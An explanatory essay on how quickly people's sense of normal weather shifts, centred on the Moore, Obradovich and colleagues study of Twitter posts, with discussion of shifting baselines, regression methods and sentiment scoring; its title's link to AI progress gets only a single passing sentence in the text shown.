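# How quickly people's sense of normal weather changes, and what that implies for noticing AI progress

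## What counts as normal weather?

People who call a January week mild are comparing it with other Januaries, though they rarely say which ones. Climate scientists make the same comparison by taking the temperature of a place in a given week, month or season and subtracting a baseline, which is the temperature they treat as normal for that place and time of year. They call the difference a temperature anomaly. A positive anomaly means the period was warmer than the baseline, so the figure means little to readers who don't know which baseline was used.

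People's sense of normal weather may shift as the climate warms. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States to estimate that people's baseline is the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. If so, people could live through decades of warming and find few of the years strange. A similar worry applies to steady gains in AI capability, but the measurements come from weather, and the analogy to AI needs its own test.

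### One week, two baselines

Weather services usually define normal as a thirty-year average. The practice dates from 1935, when the period was 1901–1930. Services now update the period every ten years, most recently from 1981–2010 to 1991–2020. A fixed baseline is an average over a set period that does not change, such as 1981–2010, while a moving baseline is recalculated each year from recent years. Official normals combine the two, because they stay fixed for a decade and then change. In a place where the 2010s were warmer than the 1980s, the last update raised the normal, so a warm spell now looks slightly less warm than the same temperatures would have looked before.

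Whether a week counts as warm or cool can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a town's average afternoon high in the third week of January was 2 °C over 1981–2010, but 5 °C over the last five years because of a run of mild winters. This year the figure is 4 °C. The week has an anomaly of +2 °C against the 1981–2010 baseline, which makes it warm, but −1 °C against the last five years, which makes it cool. Two residents could agree on every measurement, disagree about whether the week was cold, and both be right because they are using different baselines.

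Climate Central, an American non-profit that reports on climate science, looked at one winter in 239 places across the contiguous United States. The winter was warmer than the 1880–1929 average, particularly in the East and the Mountain West. Yet the group estimated that people in 159 of those places perceived more cold weeks than there were, and that people in Hartford, Connecticut, and Springfield, Massachusetts, perceived over half the winter as colder than the record showed. They were mistaken only if 1880–1929 is the right standard, and no living resident experienced most of those years.

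Opinion polls tend not to specify the baseline for normal weather. In its annual environment survey, Gallup has asked Americans whether local winter temperatures were colder than usual, about the same or warmer than usual "compared to past winters", but the question does not specify which past winters. In one round, 45% answered that temperatures had been about the same and 19% that they had been colder. A seventy-year-old who thinks of the winters of his school days and a twenty-five-year-old who thinks of the last three years can give opposite answers about the same local winter, and the pollster cannot tell whether they disagree about the weather or about what "usual" means.

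### The baselines that researchers had supposed

Researchers who wanted to relate people's views to the weather had to assume what people count as normal. Moore and colleagues list three assumptions used before their work: the person's lifetime, a recent thirty-year period, and a trailing mean, which is an average of the most recent years, updated as time passes. They add that nobody had presented empirical evidence of how individuals define normal conditions or how quickly that definition changes.

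For the lifetime baseline, they cite *Population-based emergence of unfamiliar climates* (2017). In that paper, Frame, Joshi and colleagues divided the warming at each place by the standard deviation of its annual temperatures, which measures how much one year ordinarily differs from the next. They call a climate "unusual" when this ratio reaches one, at which point an average year is as warm as a year that used to come about once in six. At two, the climate is "unfamiliar", and an average year is as warm as one that used to come once in 44. At three, it is "unknown", and an average year is as warm as one that used to come once in 740 years, far rarer than anything a person could expect to live through. They estimated that about half the world's population would live in an unfamiliar climate by around 2030.

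The three labels refer to a human lifetime, but the calculation uses 1986–2005 as the baseline for everybody, whatever their age. It therefore measures how far the climate has departed from a fixed baseline, but not whether the people living there would find the weather odd. Frame and colleagues also write that, with high emissions, today's young adults in the richer countries can expect only one year in two to be familiar from their childhoods by mid-century. This describes what they will experience only if they still judge the weather by their childhood at fifty. If their sense of normal changes every few years, they could pass from an unusual climate to an unknown one without ever finding the weather strange.

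The thirty-year baseline came from the weather services. Bohr (2017), in *Is it hot in here or is it just me?*, reviewed the baselines used by researchers studying American opinion. Several teams used thirty-year averages, while others used annual averages, ten-year averages and, in one case, a 38-year average. He concluded that there was "no established standard". A thirty-year average has the advantage of matching the official records, but it is a less plausible guess at what people treat as normal, because a 25-year-old respondent has not lived through thirty winters to average.

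Bohr took four national surveys from 2013 and 2014 and compared the temperature in each respondent's state, in the month of the survey, with the average for that month over the preceding five years. On this measure, about 36% of respondents lived in states at least 3 °F colder than the baseline and about 13% in states at least 3 °F warmer. He chose a short window because he cared more about the expectations people form socially, through talk and news, than about the statistical record, and because some climatologists had argued that shorter averages predict the coming season better than thirty-year ones. He also ran his analysis with one-year and ten-year baselines as a check. His choice of five years was reasoned and turned out to be close to the later Twitter estimate, but he had no way to observe which years his respondents had in mind.

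Moore and colleagues cite a 2014 study of perceived winter warming by McCright, Dunlap and Xiao as an example of a trailing mean. Bohr says the same study measured winters against a thirty-year average. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a thirty-year average can also move forward every year. A baseline's length and whether it moves both affect how much warming a person would notice. A moving thirty-year average still includes years from a noticeably cooler climate, whereas a five-year average mostly doesn't.

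### Why theory does not settle the choice

The choice of averaging period would hardly matter in a stationary climate, meaning one whose averages and year-to-year swings stay the same from decade to decade. Averages over five years, thirty years or a lifetime would all estimate the same number, and the longer ones would be better estimates because one freak winter would affect them less.

As the climate warms, averages taken over different periods drift apart, so there is no longer a single figure for normal, though each average is correct for its own period. A long window still gives a steadier average, but it includes years from a climate that no longer exists. A short window stays close to present conditions but shifts sharply whenever two or three odd years come together. The better choice depends on what the baseline is for. Measuring how much people have altered the climate requires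 a baseline from before industrialisation, while someone deciding how much heating oil to store for next winter would do better with recent years. Scientists use baselines across this whole range, as Moore and colleagues point out, and they can justify each choice by its purpose.

A person complaining about the cold has no stated purpose that would determine which years to compare it with. Moore and colleagues say the public's baseline is even harder to derive from theory than the scientists' own, because it may depend on generational turnover, memory limitations and cognitive biases. For example, a single winter of burst pipes might affect someone's sense of normal more than four unremarkable ones, though no climatologist would weight an average that way. These influences do not all work in the same direction, and none implies a specific number of years, so the length of the baseline had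 to be estimated by observing what people do.

### Shifting baseline syndrome

Ecologists worried about shifting baselines long before anyone measured one for weather. The usual starting point is "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries", a short 1995 paper by the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly. He was concerned that scientists in his field treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as natural and measure later losses against them. Stocks shrink over those careers, and the next generation of scientists takes the smaller stocks as its baseline. If stocks fall by 30% during each of three successive careers, about a third of the original fish are left, but no scientist has recorded a loss of more than 30%.

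Fishing communities show gaps of this kind. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, even though the old fishers were still alive and could have told them.

Relatively few studies have tested the syndrome directly, and their results do not all agree. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, noted that there was little empirical evidence for it and found some in public perceptions of British birds. Older participants were more likely to have an accurate sense of how house sparrows and tree pipits had declined, and more likely to support conserving them, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020).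 However, *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* reports that people's experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought species were, had been at their peak, or should be. A power analysis, which estimates what a larger sample could have detected, suggested that any effect would be too small to matter much in practice. Differences between species in these studies also make it hard to give one general rate at which people's perceptions of nature shift.

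Conservation researchers have named two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, each generation grows up with a poorer environment, takes it as normal, and never learns what its parents knew. In personal amnesia, a person lives through the change but forgets it. The bird study found mostly generational amnesia, but a few participants showed the personal form. According to Anthropocene Magazine, they had a good idea of how common the birds were at present but remembered no change from the past.

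The weather research concerns change within one person's life. Moore and colleagues note that a baseline that resets in under a decade moves far faster than one generation replaces another. "Amnesia" may be too strong a word for this, though, because people can remember the older weather without using it as their standard. A woman can remember that the pond froze every winter when she was ten and still call this January cold because the last four were warmer. Counts of what people post about the weather show the standard they apply, but not what they could recall if prompted. The difference matters in practice because a reminder can help someone who still has the memory, while someone who has lost it needs a record.

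### The frog, and two ways of getting used to something

Moore and colleagues use "boiling frog effect" for a pattern in human behaviour in which people never correct a harmful change because it comes gradually, even though they would have chosen to avoid it if they had seen it coming. The name comes from a story they call apocryphal, in which a frog leaps out of boiling water but stays in slowly heated water until it cooks. Modern biologists reject the story, since a frog in slowly warming water grows restless and leaves if it can, and a frog dropped into boiling water dies.

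By that definition, people who stop remarking on hot summers are boiling frogs only if the summers still hurt them. Suppose a town has its first week of damp 35 °C heat and everyone talks about it. Five summers later the same heat returns and hardly anyone mentions it. The townspeople may have bought air conditioners, moved outdoor work to the early morning and learned to check on elderly neighbours, so that they sleep better and fewer of them fall ill. This is adaptation, a real fall in the harm or discomfort that a condition causes. Or they may sleep as badly and fall ill as often as they did the first time, but now expect it in July. This is normalisation, in which a condition ceases to seem unusual whether or not it still does harm.

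People casually say "they got used to the heat" or "they adapted" both when a town has found ways to cope with heat and when the heat has only come to seem normal. If people stop complaining because they have adapted, that is good news, and it suggests that households can cope with a good deal of warming on their own. But if the heat has just come to seem normal, the harm continues without the complaints that might have led someone to act on it. Both can happen together, in any proportion. For example, a family may buy a fan that relieves half of their discomfort and stop mentioning the rest because it now seems normal.

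Adaptation and normalisation both reduce how often people remark on the weather, so a count of remarks cannot distinguish between them. To tell them apart, researchers also need to measure how badly the heat or cold affects people in the same places and years.

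## How quickly do people stop remarking on unusual temperatures?

Moore and colleagues studied how long an unusual temperature keeps drawing comment when it recurs every year. They call the amount of comment a temperature provokes its "remarkability", and they measure it by counting social media posts about the weather. They found that in cold weather, a week 3 °C colder than its 1981–1990 average prompts extra posts at first, but no extra posts after more than five such years in a row. Their posts span less than three years, so they inferred this decline by comparing places and seasons with different weather histories, rather than observing it in any one place.

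### Counting posts about the weather

The data are 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 12.8 million users, or about 170 each, with a device location in the continental United States, from March 2014 to the end of November 2016. Nick Obradovich, one of the researchers, had already spent years collecting posts to study how weather affects mood, according to *UC Davis and Max Planck Institute*, Twitter's promotional page about the project. Posts have an advantage over polls here because people who post about the cold have already decided that it is worth mentioning, without a pollster prompting them to consider whether the winter was colder than usual, a question that may never have occurred to them.

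The researchers counted any post that contained at least one word from a list as a weather post. This method is crude, since a list that includes "cold" would also pick up posts about having a cold. The team checked the sorting by hand on 6,000 posts, which Smithsonian Magazine mistook for the sample that the study analysed.

*Weather impacts expressed sentiment* (Baylis, Obradovich and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same people, gives an idea of how often such a list goes wrong. They used a large dictionary of weather terms that flagged about 4% of Twitter posts. They read 1,000 of the flagged posts and judged that only about 28% were about the weather. Of 1,000 posts the dictionary had not flagged, 0.2% were about the weather. At those rates, the dictionary would flag 4,000 of every 100,000 posts, but only about 1,100 of those would be about the weather, and it would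 miss about 190 other weather posts. Obradovich told Twitter that his group had already built its weather classifiers when Moore approached him, so the 2019 list probably made similar mistakes, though the two lists may differ.

The count includes so many irrelevant posts that it understates people's reactions to temperature. If the number of real weather posts doubled and everything else stayed the same, the flagged total would rise by only 28%. But irrelevant posts would not make a reaction fade over the years unless they became rarer specifically in places where the same weather kept returning, and there is no obvious reason they would. Moore and Obradovich (2020), in *Using remarkability to define coastal flooding thresholds*, later checked a similar word list for posts about floods. They found that 64% of the flagged posts had nothing to do with flooding, but this error rate did not vary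 with the height of the tide.

Bad weather also makes people post more about everything. Minor, Moro and Obradovich (2023), in *Adverse weather amplifies social media activity*, found that freezing temperatures raised the number of Twitter posts with no weather words by about 4%, compared with days of 15–20 °C. Moore and colleagues allow for the number of users in each county and week, but this would not account for the same users posting more often. The problem is probably small. In Minor and colleagues' data, weather posts averaged about 4% of all posts, and freezing temperatures raised that share by nearly two percentage points. Weather posts therefore increased by something like half relative to other posts, and a general rise of 4% explains little of that increase.

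The make-up of the sample is a more serious limitation. The 12.8 million users amount to about 4% of the American population and are not representative of it. Baylis and colleagues note that in the early 2010s nearly 70% of American adults online used Facebook, while between 15% and 30% used Twitter, and that older people were less likely to use either. Age could greatly affect the length of a baseline. A 22-year-old remembers perhaps fifteen winters, while a 70-year-old can draw on four times as many and may give some weight to the earlier ones. An older sample might therefore produce a longer baseline, but the Twitter data can't be used to check this because, according to Moore and Obradovich, demographic information on the users is not available.

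The data also include only users who let Twitter attach a location to their posts. In late 2014 the company changed how it handled locations, and the number of users in the data dropped sharply. The analysis adjusts for the number of users, but not for any change in the kinds of people who remained. Such a change would distort the results only if it differed between places with different weather histories.

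### How three years of posts can reveal a longer process

Moore and colleagues averaged daily maximum temperatures by county and week. They used weeks because people plausibly think of the time of year in periods of about that length, such as the end of March or the middle of November. They then measured anomalies from each county's average for the same week of the year over 1981–1990, the first decade in their temperature records.

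The 1981–1990 average is only a common zero point that puts this year's temperature and those of earlier years on one scale. Using it does not require assuming that people treat the 1980s as normal. The posts are then used to work out which earlier years affect how much people remark on the temperature.

Suppose two counties each have a week in January 2015 that is 3 °C below the 1981–1990 average. Most Januaries since 2007 have been about that cold in one county and mild in the other. If people judge the weather against a fixed baseline, people in both counties should post about the cold equally. If recent years determine what people treat as normal, those in the county with mild Januaries should post more. The comparison also works within a single county, because its Januaries may have become colder since the 1980s while its Octobers became warmer. The researchers mapped how temperatures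 changed between 1981–1990 and 2011–2015 for one week in each month, and the changes varied widely across the country and through the year. Because counties had different weather before the posts began in 2014, under three years of posts can reveal the influence of much older weather.

Comparing two counties directly could mislead, because one might be a farming area where people talk about the weather constantly. The researchers therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Their outcome was the logarithm of a county's weekly number of weather posts, so they measured effects as percentage changes and could compare large counties with small ones. They held constant the number of Twitter users, and also rain, humidity and cloud cover, so that complaints about a wet week would not count as complaints about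 a cold one.

The regression also includes three sets of fixed effects, which are allowances for whatever the members of a group have in common:

- An allowance for each county removes lasting differences between counties, such as the farmers' interest in the weather.
- An allowance for each combination of state and calendar month, such as December in California, removes the usual seasonal pattern of comment in that state.
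- An allowance for each year removes changes common to the whole country, such as a change in how people use Twitter.

To find out which past years matter, Moore and colleagues gave the regression each county's temperature anomalies for the same week over the previous fifteen years. This is a distributed lag model, so called because it spreads the influence of temperature over a series of earlier dates. In simplified form it is:

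ln *N* = *f*₀(*a*₀) + *f*₁(*a*₁) + *f*₂(*a*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*a*₁₅) + *g* ln *U* + *W* + *C* + *S* + *Y* + *e*

*N* is the number of weather posts in the county that week, and *U* is the number of users. *a*₀ is that week's anomaly, *a*₁ is the anomaly in the same week one year earlier, and so on. Each *f* is a curve showing how posts change with the size of that year's anomaly, because a 6 °C anomaly might not have twice the effect of a 3 °C one. *W* is the effect of rain, humidity and cloud. *C*, *S* and *Y* adjust for county, state and month, and year, respectively, and *e* is the variation the model doesn't explain.

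The curves for past years should depend on people's baseline. If people compare every January with those of 1981–1990, January 2010 doesn't affect what they post in 2015, and *f*₁ to *f*₁₅ should all be close to zero. If they use a moving thirty-year average, each of the fifteen past years should have a small, roughly equal effect opposite to the present year's, so that earlier cold slightly reduces comment on cold now. If they use only the last few years, those years should have large opposing effects and the older ones should have none. Researchers can therefore use the model to test the baselines that earlier researchers had assumed.

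The model uses the county's weather history, though, and some residents lived elsewhere for part of it. A woman who moved from Florida to Minnesota last year will find her second winter there as startling as her first, however many cold winters the county has had. Newcomers probably make the effect of past weather look weaker than it is for people who didn't move.

### Boredom and news coverage

Before looking at individual past years, Moore and colleagues checked whether recent weather affected how much people posted about the weather. People posted more about a temperature that was unusual for their area and season than about the same temperature where it was typical. Around 22 °C, in the middle of the range, they commented equally on unusual warmth and unusual cold. Towards the extremes, they mostly remarked on extra cold when it was already cold and extra heat when it was already hot.

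In counties where the previous five years had been warmer than 1981–1990, people posted less about warm temperatures and more about cold ones. The reverse was true in counties that had recently cooled. Models also fitted the data better when they included a county's temperature history.

People in the warming counties posted more about cold, which suggests that their expectations had changed and not just that they were bored with the weather. Boredom could explain fewer posts about heat, since someone who has posted about it for three summers may have run out of things to say while finding it as abnormal as ever. But people who were tired of the weather as a subject would post less about cold too. A higher baseline explains both changes, because it makes a warm week seem more ordinary and a cold week stranger.

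People might also tire of heat in particular, and mention a cold week because it gives them something new to talk about. This kind of boredom is harder to rule out, because counts of posts can't distinguish it from a change in what people treat as normal. Asking people directly might, since someone who was only bored with the heat would still say that the summer had been unusually hot. People could also have stopped mentioning the cold because they had adapted to it, but Moore and colleagues scored the mood of other posts and found no evidence of adaptation.

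News organisations could produce the same pattern if editors lose interest in a story before the public does. Media accounts made up less than 5% of the posts in a sample the researchers inspected, too few to produce the decline by themselves. But ordinary users also post about what they see in the news. If a local station leads with unusual cold in the first year and no longer covers it by the fourth, its viewers may well post less even if their view of what is normal hasn't changed. The researchers acknowledge that editorial judgement could account for part of the decline, but their data do not show how much.

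### Cold weeks, and hot and humid ones

People reacted differently to anomalies in cold weather and in hot weather, so Moore and colleagues ran the fifteen-year model separately on each. The cold sample is the quarter of the data with the lowest baseline temperatures, all below 13.6 °C. In that sample, about one week in five was at least 3 °C colder than the 1981–1990 average, about half were within 3 °C of it, and around 30% were more than 3 °C warmer.

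Within this sample, colder weeks drew more posts, but cold in the same week two to eight years earlier reduced the number. The effects of those past years are precisely estimated and together cancel the effect of the present cold, so a −3 °C anomaly is no longer remarkable in a county that has had one for more than five years in a row. Warm anomalies in cold weather showed an equal and opposite pattern. The results held when the researchers modelled the response to temperature and the influence of past years in other ways.

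The researchers got the five-year figure by estimating the effect of each past year separately and adding the effects together, not by observing counties through five such years in a row. If one week in five is that cold and each year is independent of the last, the same week would be that cold five years in a row in only about one in 3,000 cases. Real runs must be more common than this, because some places stay cooler than their 1980s average for years at a time, but they are still rare. Adding the effects assumes that five cold winters in a row affect people as much as five separate ones. That could be wrong in either direction. People might get used to unbroken cold more quickly, or they might notice the run itself and start saying that the winters have changed.

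For hot weather, the researchers took the quarter of the data with the highest usual temperatures, above 28.3 °C, and kept only weeks with relative humidity over 80%, because humidity makes heat harder on the body. Together, these conditions correspond to a heat index, or "feels like" temperature, of at least 32 °C. A +3 °C anomaly led to extra posts, and this effect faded even faster than the effect of cold.

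The evidence for hot weather is weaker. The sample is smaller, and the estimates for past years are less precise. Only about 5% of weeks in the sample had anomalies of +3 °C or more, so a run of several such years is largely hypothetical. When the researchers put the drier places back in, present heat had a smaller effect on posts, and the margins of error became large, especially for past years.

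They suggest two reasons for this. Dry heat may cause less discomfort, giving people less to complain about. The humidity rule may instead matter because it removes hot south-western states such as Texas and Arizona, where air conditioning is very common and people can avoid much of the heat. Either would explain why people in these places react less to a hot week, which leaves little fading to measure. The result for heat is therefore a finding about humid places, and it is not yet known how quickly people in Phoenix come to treat a hotter June as ordinary.

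### Two years, five years and eight years

People who report on the study often confuse three of its figures. A repeated cold anomaly stops drawing extra comment after roughly five years. Moore and colleagues estimate that the learning period, their term for the past years whose weather reduces comment on similar weather now, runs from two to eight years ago. They found that the weather of two to four years ago has the largest effect within that period.

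To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a −3 °C week raises weather posts by 10% when no earlier years were cold. Cold last year does not change that increase. Cold two years ago and cold three years ago each reduce it by 3 percentage points, and cold four years ago reduces it by 2. The reduction keeps shrinking for earlier years and reaches zero at the ninth.

| Cold years in a row before this one | Extra posts this year | Weight of the earliest of those years in the baseline |
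|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% |

In this example the extra comment starts to fade in the second year and finishes fading in the eighth, but nine-tenths of it has gone by the fifth. With real data the last 1% would fall within the margin of error, and a researcher would report that the cold was no longer remarkable after about five years. This may be why the paper gives five years, while Moore said in Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* that remarkability starts to decline after two years in a row and that "after eight years it completely declines".

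In the study, repeated unusual weather takes five years to become unremarkable, though weather from six or seven years ago still has some influence on the baseline. The study did not measure forgetting, but other, less precise accounts describe the result that way. UC Davis' press release, *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, says that people base their idea of normal on the past two to eight years, then quotes Moore as saying that people tend to forget what happened more than about five years ago. WIRED gives only the five years and describes it as the time people take to forget what used to be normal.

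Moore and colleagues turned the effects of past years into a formula for the moving baseline:

*B* = *w*₂*T*₂ + *w*₃*T*₃ + … + *w*₈*T*₈

*B* is the baseline for a county and week, *T*₂ is the anomaly in the same week two years ago, and the weights *w* add up to one. If *β*₂ is the estimated effect on posts of the anomaly two years ago, and likewise for the other years, the weight of year *k* is its share of the total:

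*wₖ* = *βₖ* / (*β*₂ + *β*₃ + … + *β*₈)

The baseline therefore gives the most weight to the years that most reduce how much people remark on a temperature. Suppose that in one county the third week of January was 3 °C above the 1981–1990 average two years ago, 2 °C above it three and four years ago, 1 °C above it five years ago, equal to it six and seven years ago, and 1 °C below it eight years ago. With the invented weights from the table, the baseline is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.02, or about 2 °C above the 1981–1990 average. If the same week this year is 1 °C above that average, the formula implies that residents will find it about 1 °C colder than normal.

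The formula leaves out last year, which is odd, because last winter ought to be the easiest to remember. The method may partly explain this, because the model forces the effect of temperature to vary smoothly from one year to the next. In cold weather, present cold increases comment and cold two years ago reduces it, so a smooth curve between them has to pass through zero somewhere near last year, whether or not people ignore last year's weather. A second cold winter may also feel like a continuation of the first and get people talking about both. The greater weight on years two to four is easier to interpret, and Moore and colleagues take it as support for recency bias, the tendency to give recent experience more weight than older experience.

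The researchers take all the weights from the cold sample, at an anomaly of −3 °C, and apply them to the whole year. They chose the cold sample because its estimates were more precise and because comment faded more slowly there, so that any error would make baselines look slower to change than they are. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on comment fading faster in hot weather, which is the less certain of the two results. The study does not separately estimate how long comment takes to fade in spring and autumn weeks of around 20 °C, which fall in neither sample.

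### Evidence from other data

No known study has replicated the fade in another country, platform or period, even though the paper by Moore and colleagues has 176 citations in Scopus, a database of academic research. Several later studies use similar data for other questions. *The Language of Weather* (2024) also examines reactions to weather on Twitter, and aims to separate the effects of absolute temperatures from those of temperatures unusual for the area, but its stated aims do not include tracking how reactions change over the years. In *How weather impacts expressed sentiment in Russia*, Smetanin (2022) applied the method to 2.76 million posts from seven Russian cities on the social network Odnoklassniki, but he measured how positive the posts were rather than how often people mentioned the weather. The flood study by Moore and Obradovich found hints of a similar fade, but it used Twitter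 posts from the same months, so any peculiarity of the original data could affect it too.

Peter Howe, a geographer who studies how people understand climate and did not work on the study, told WIRED that the effect the researchers had found was real. His expert opinion of the analysis is useful, but it is not an independent test. Even reanalyzing the same posts would take some effort, because Twitter's terms barred the researchers from sharing the raw data, and another team would have had to get it from the company.

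A study in another country would be useful because the United States is unusual in ways that could affect the answer. Baylis and colleagues point out that its climate is mostly temperate and that it has one of the highest rates of air conditioning in the world. Where few homes have air conditioning, a hot week is harder to ignore, and people might mention it for longer.

Posts from another period would provide an even better test, because these cover only two full winters, 2014–15 and 2015–16, and most of the evidence on cold comes from those winters. The short period also means that each past year in the model corresponds to only a few calendar years. Weather from five years earlier, for example, is always the weather of 2009, 2010 or 2011. If one of those winters was memorable for some other reason, such as a major blizzard, it could distort the estimate for that part of the learning period.

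The estimate of two to eight years could be a product of the particular winters between 2006 and 2014, even with billions of posts, because neighbouring counties share most of their weather. The researchers' margins of error allow for this within each state, but a cold spell often covers ten states at once, so the margins may be too narrow. If a study of posts from the early 2020s, which would draw on a different set of past winters, produced the same estimate, it would be much less likely that the 2006 to 2014 winters explained the result.

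## Do people stop minding the weather when they stop remarking on it?

People might stop posting about cold weeks because they have adapted or because the cold has come to seem normal, and Moore and colleagues use mood to tell these explanations apart. If people have adapted, a cold week should bother them less in the sixth year than in the first. If the cold only seems more normal, their mood should be as bad as before even though they post less.

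An improvement in mood would be hard to interpret, because surprise itself can be unpleasant. People might feel better in the sixth year only because they expected the cold, even if they hadn't bought warmer coats. If their mood did not improve, that would be clearer evidence that they had not adapted. It would also suggest that they have few good ways of coping, since people who expect a cold January have reason to prepare for it.

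### Scoring the mood of posts

Moore and colleagues measured expressed sentiment by using software to score how positive or negative the wording of people's posts was. They used only posts without weather words, because they had already counted complaints about the cold as remarks on the weather. An unusually bitter post about a late bus on a freezing day, by contrast, reveals something about the writer's mood.

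Moore and colleagues scored the posts with two tools. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a dictionary that sorts words into categories, including positive and negative emotion. When Baylis and colleagues used it on Twitter, on average about 35% of posts contained a positive word and about 19% contained a negative one. VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning) also starts from a word list, but it adjusts the scores for grammar, such as negation and emphasis, so it can tell "not good" from "good". Moore and colleagues subtracted negative sentiment from positive to get a single score.

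They then reran their fifteen-year model with this score in place of the number of weather posts, and with metropolitan areas instead of counties. Unusual cold in cold weather made people's wording more negative, and so did unusual heat in hot, humid weather. Both effects remained after five to ten years of the same anomaly, long after people had stopped posting more than usual about the weather. As with the number of posts, the researchers got these results by adding up the estimated effects of separate years.

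### Are these people boiling frogs?

Moore and colleagues call this evidence of a boiling frog effect, because the weather continues to affect people who no longer find it worth mentioning. But their definition also requires that people never correct the harm, and data on comments and mood can't show that. For example, a town's residents could stop posting about hot summers and still plant shade trees.

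It is also unclear how much adaptation the data rule out. Finding no evidence of adaptation could mean that familiar and unfamiliar cold have nearly the same effect on mood, or that the estimates are too rough to reveal a difference. Moore and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, but do not say how much adaptation those ranges would allow.

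Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cold week lowers the mood score by 10 points in the first year. After eight such years the estimate is 9 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 15. The interval excludes zero, so the cold still bothers people, but its effect may have shrunk by as much as 70%, to 3 points. To find out whether people adapted, the researchers would need to estimate the difference in the effect between the first year and the eighth, with a confidence interval.

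The results are therefore better evidence against complete adaptation than against partial adaptation. They show that comment faded faster than discomfort, but they leave unclear whether people have adapted to none of the effect or to most of it, which matters a great deal for judging how much warming households can handle by themselves. The uncertainty is probably greatest for heat, as it was for the estimates of comment.

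### How well does software read mood?

Baylis and colleagues describe their sentiment scores as an "imperfect and noisy proxy" for emotion. Software that relies on word lists tends to miss sarcasm, so it would count "the weather is just great" as praise even when someone posts it during a storm. Reagan compared such tools in a doctoral dissertation and found them unsuitable for single sentences but otherwise generally robust. Random mistakes like these would not make the effect of cold appear to last for ten years, but they would make it harder to tell whether that effect had partly faded.

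The effect is also small compared with everything else that influences what people write. *Modeling Spatiotemporal Factors Associated With Sentiment on Twitter* reports correlations of about 0.04 between weather and the shares of positive and negative posts, so weather accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. Differences between cities accounted for far more of it.

Even so, the effect appears in several large datasets. Baylis and colleagues analysed 2.4 billion Facebook posts from 2009–2012 and 1.1 billion Twitter posts from 2013–2016, all from the 75 largest American metropolitan areas. On Facebook, positive wording became more common as the day's maximum temperature rose to 20 °C and less common above 30 °C. The pattern on Twitter was similar, but the effect of a freezing day was 45% as large as on Facebook. When they removed Twitter posts with weather words, 84% of the freezing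 effect remained, so most of it did not come from complaints about the cold. In this sample, the drop in positive wording on a freezing day was 62% as large as the drop caused by the October 2015 floods in Charlotte, North Carolina.

The filter misses a few posts about the weather, but they can't explain why the bad mood lasts. If they caused it, the mood should have faded as people commented on the weather less.

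Evidence from China suggests that these scores can detect adaptation when it is large. *A 43-Million-Person Investigation into Weather and Expressed Sentiment in a Changing Climate* (Wang, Obradovich and Zheng, 2020) scored 440 million posts from 2014 on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and left out those with weather words. Cities north of a line along the Huai River and the Qinling Mountains get heavily subsidised central heating in winter, while cities south of it do not. The study compared cities near the line on either side. Cold had no statistically significant effect on mood in the northern cities. The difference from the southern cities was clear among the 68 cities within five degrees of latitude of the line, but less certain among the 55 within four degrees. Central heating is a much bigger improvement than most households could make in a few years, so the scores might still miss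 smaller improvements.

Surveys avoid the problems of software by asking people how they felt. *Increasing ambient temperature reduces emotional well-being* (Noelke, McGovern and colleagues, 2016) used telephone interviews with 1.9 million Americans from 2008 to 2013. Respondents said whether they had felt happiness, stress, anger and other emotions for much of the previous day. Compared with days averaging 10–16 °C, days averaging 21–27 °C lowered well-being by 1.6% of a standard deviation, and days above 32 °C lowered it by 4.4%. This result matches the social media studies, which also found that heat makes people feel worse.

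It found that days averaging below −7 °C raised well-being by 3.1% of a standard deviation, whereas Baylis and colleagues and Moore and colleagues found that cold made posts more negative. *Temperature and Temperament* (Baylis, 2015), an earlier study of more than a billion Twitter posts, found only limited evidence of an effect at low temperatures, but a sharp decline in mood above 21 °C. The difference in mood between days of 16–21 °C and days of 27–32 °C was about as large as that between Sundays and Mondays. The published version (Baylis, 2020) reports that both heat and cold lowered mood in the United States, with similar relationships in four of six other English-speaking countries.

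Differences in method may explain some of this. Noelke and colleagues used the day's average temperature, while Moore and colleagues used departures from a local baseline. Age may matter too, because the survey found that very cold days made people over 45 feel better, but that temperature had only small and statistically insignificant effects on younger adults. Still, Moore and colleagues' estimates of how people stop remarking on unusual weather are most precise for cold, where the mood of posts is a less certain guide to how people feel. The evidence that heat makes people feel worse is more consistent, but there are fewer data on how that effect changes over the years.

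### Do people in hotter places mind heat less?

Fifteen years may be too short to see a town change its buildings and habits, but places that have been hot for generations have had time to adapt. If they have, the same heat should affect people there less than it affects people in cooler places.

Noelke and colleagues split their respondents' home areas into two halves, one with hotter summers and one with milder summers. They found no consistent evidence that heat affected well-being differently in the two halves. But the milder areas had few very hot days, so the comparison is least reliable at the temperatures where adaptation would matter most.

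In Britain, mood does seem to depend on the local climate. Young, Arthur and Williams (2025), in *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*, scored the sentiment of 401,160 Twitter posts from 2021 containing the word "weather". Posts from the cooler north were most positive at a lower temperature than posts from the south. The researchers then measured temperature in standard deviations from each place's average over the previous ten years, and sentiment relative to each region's norm. On this scale the northern and southern curves nearly matched, both peaking about 1.5 standard deviations above the local average temperature.

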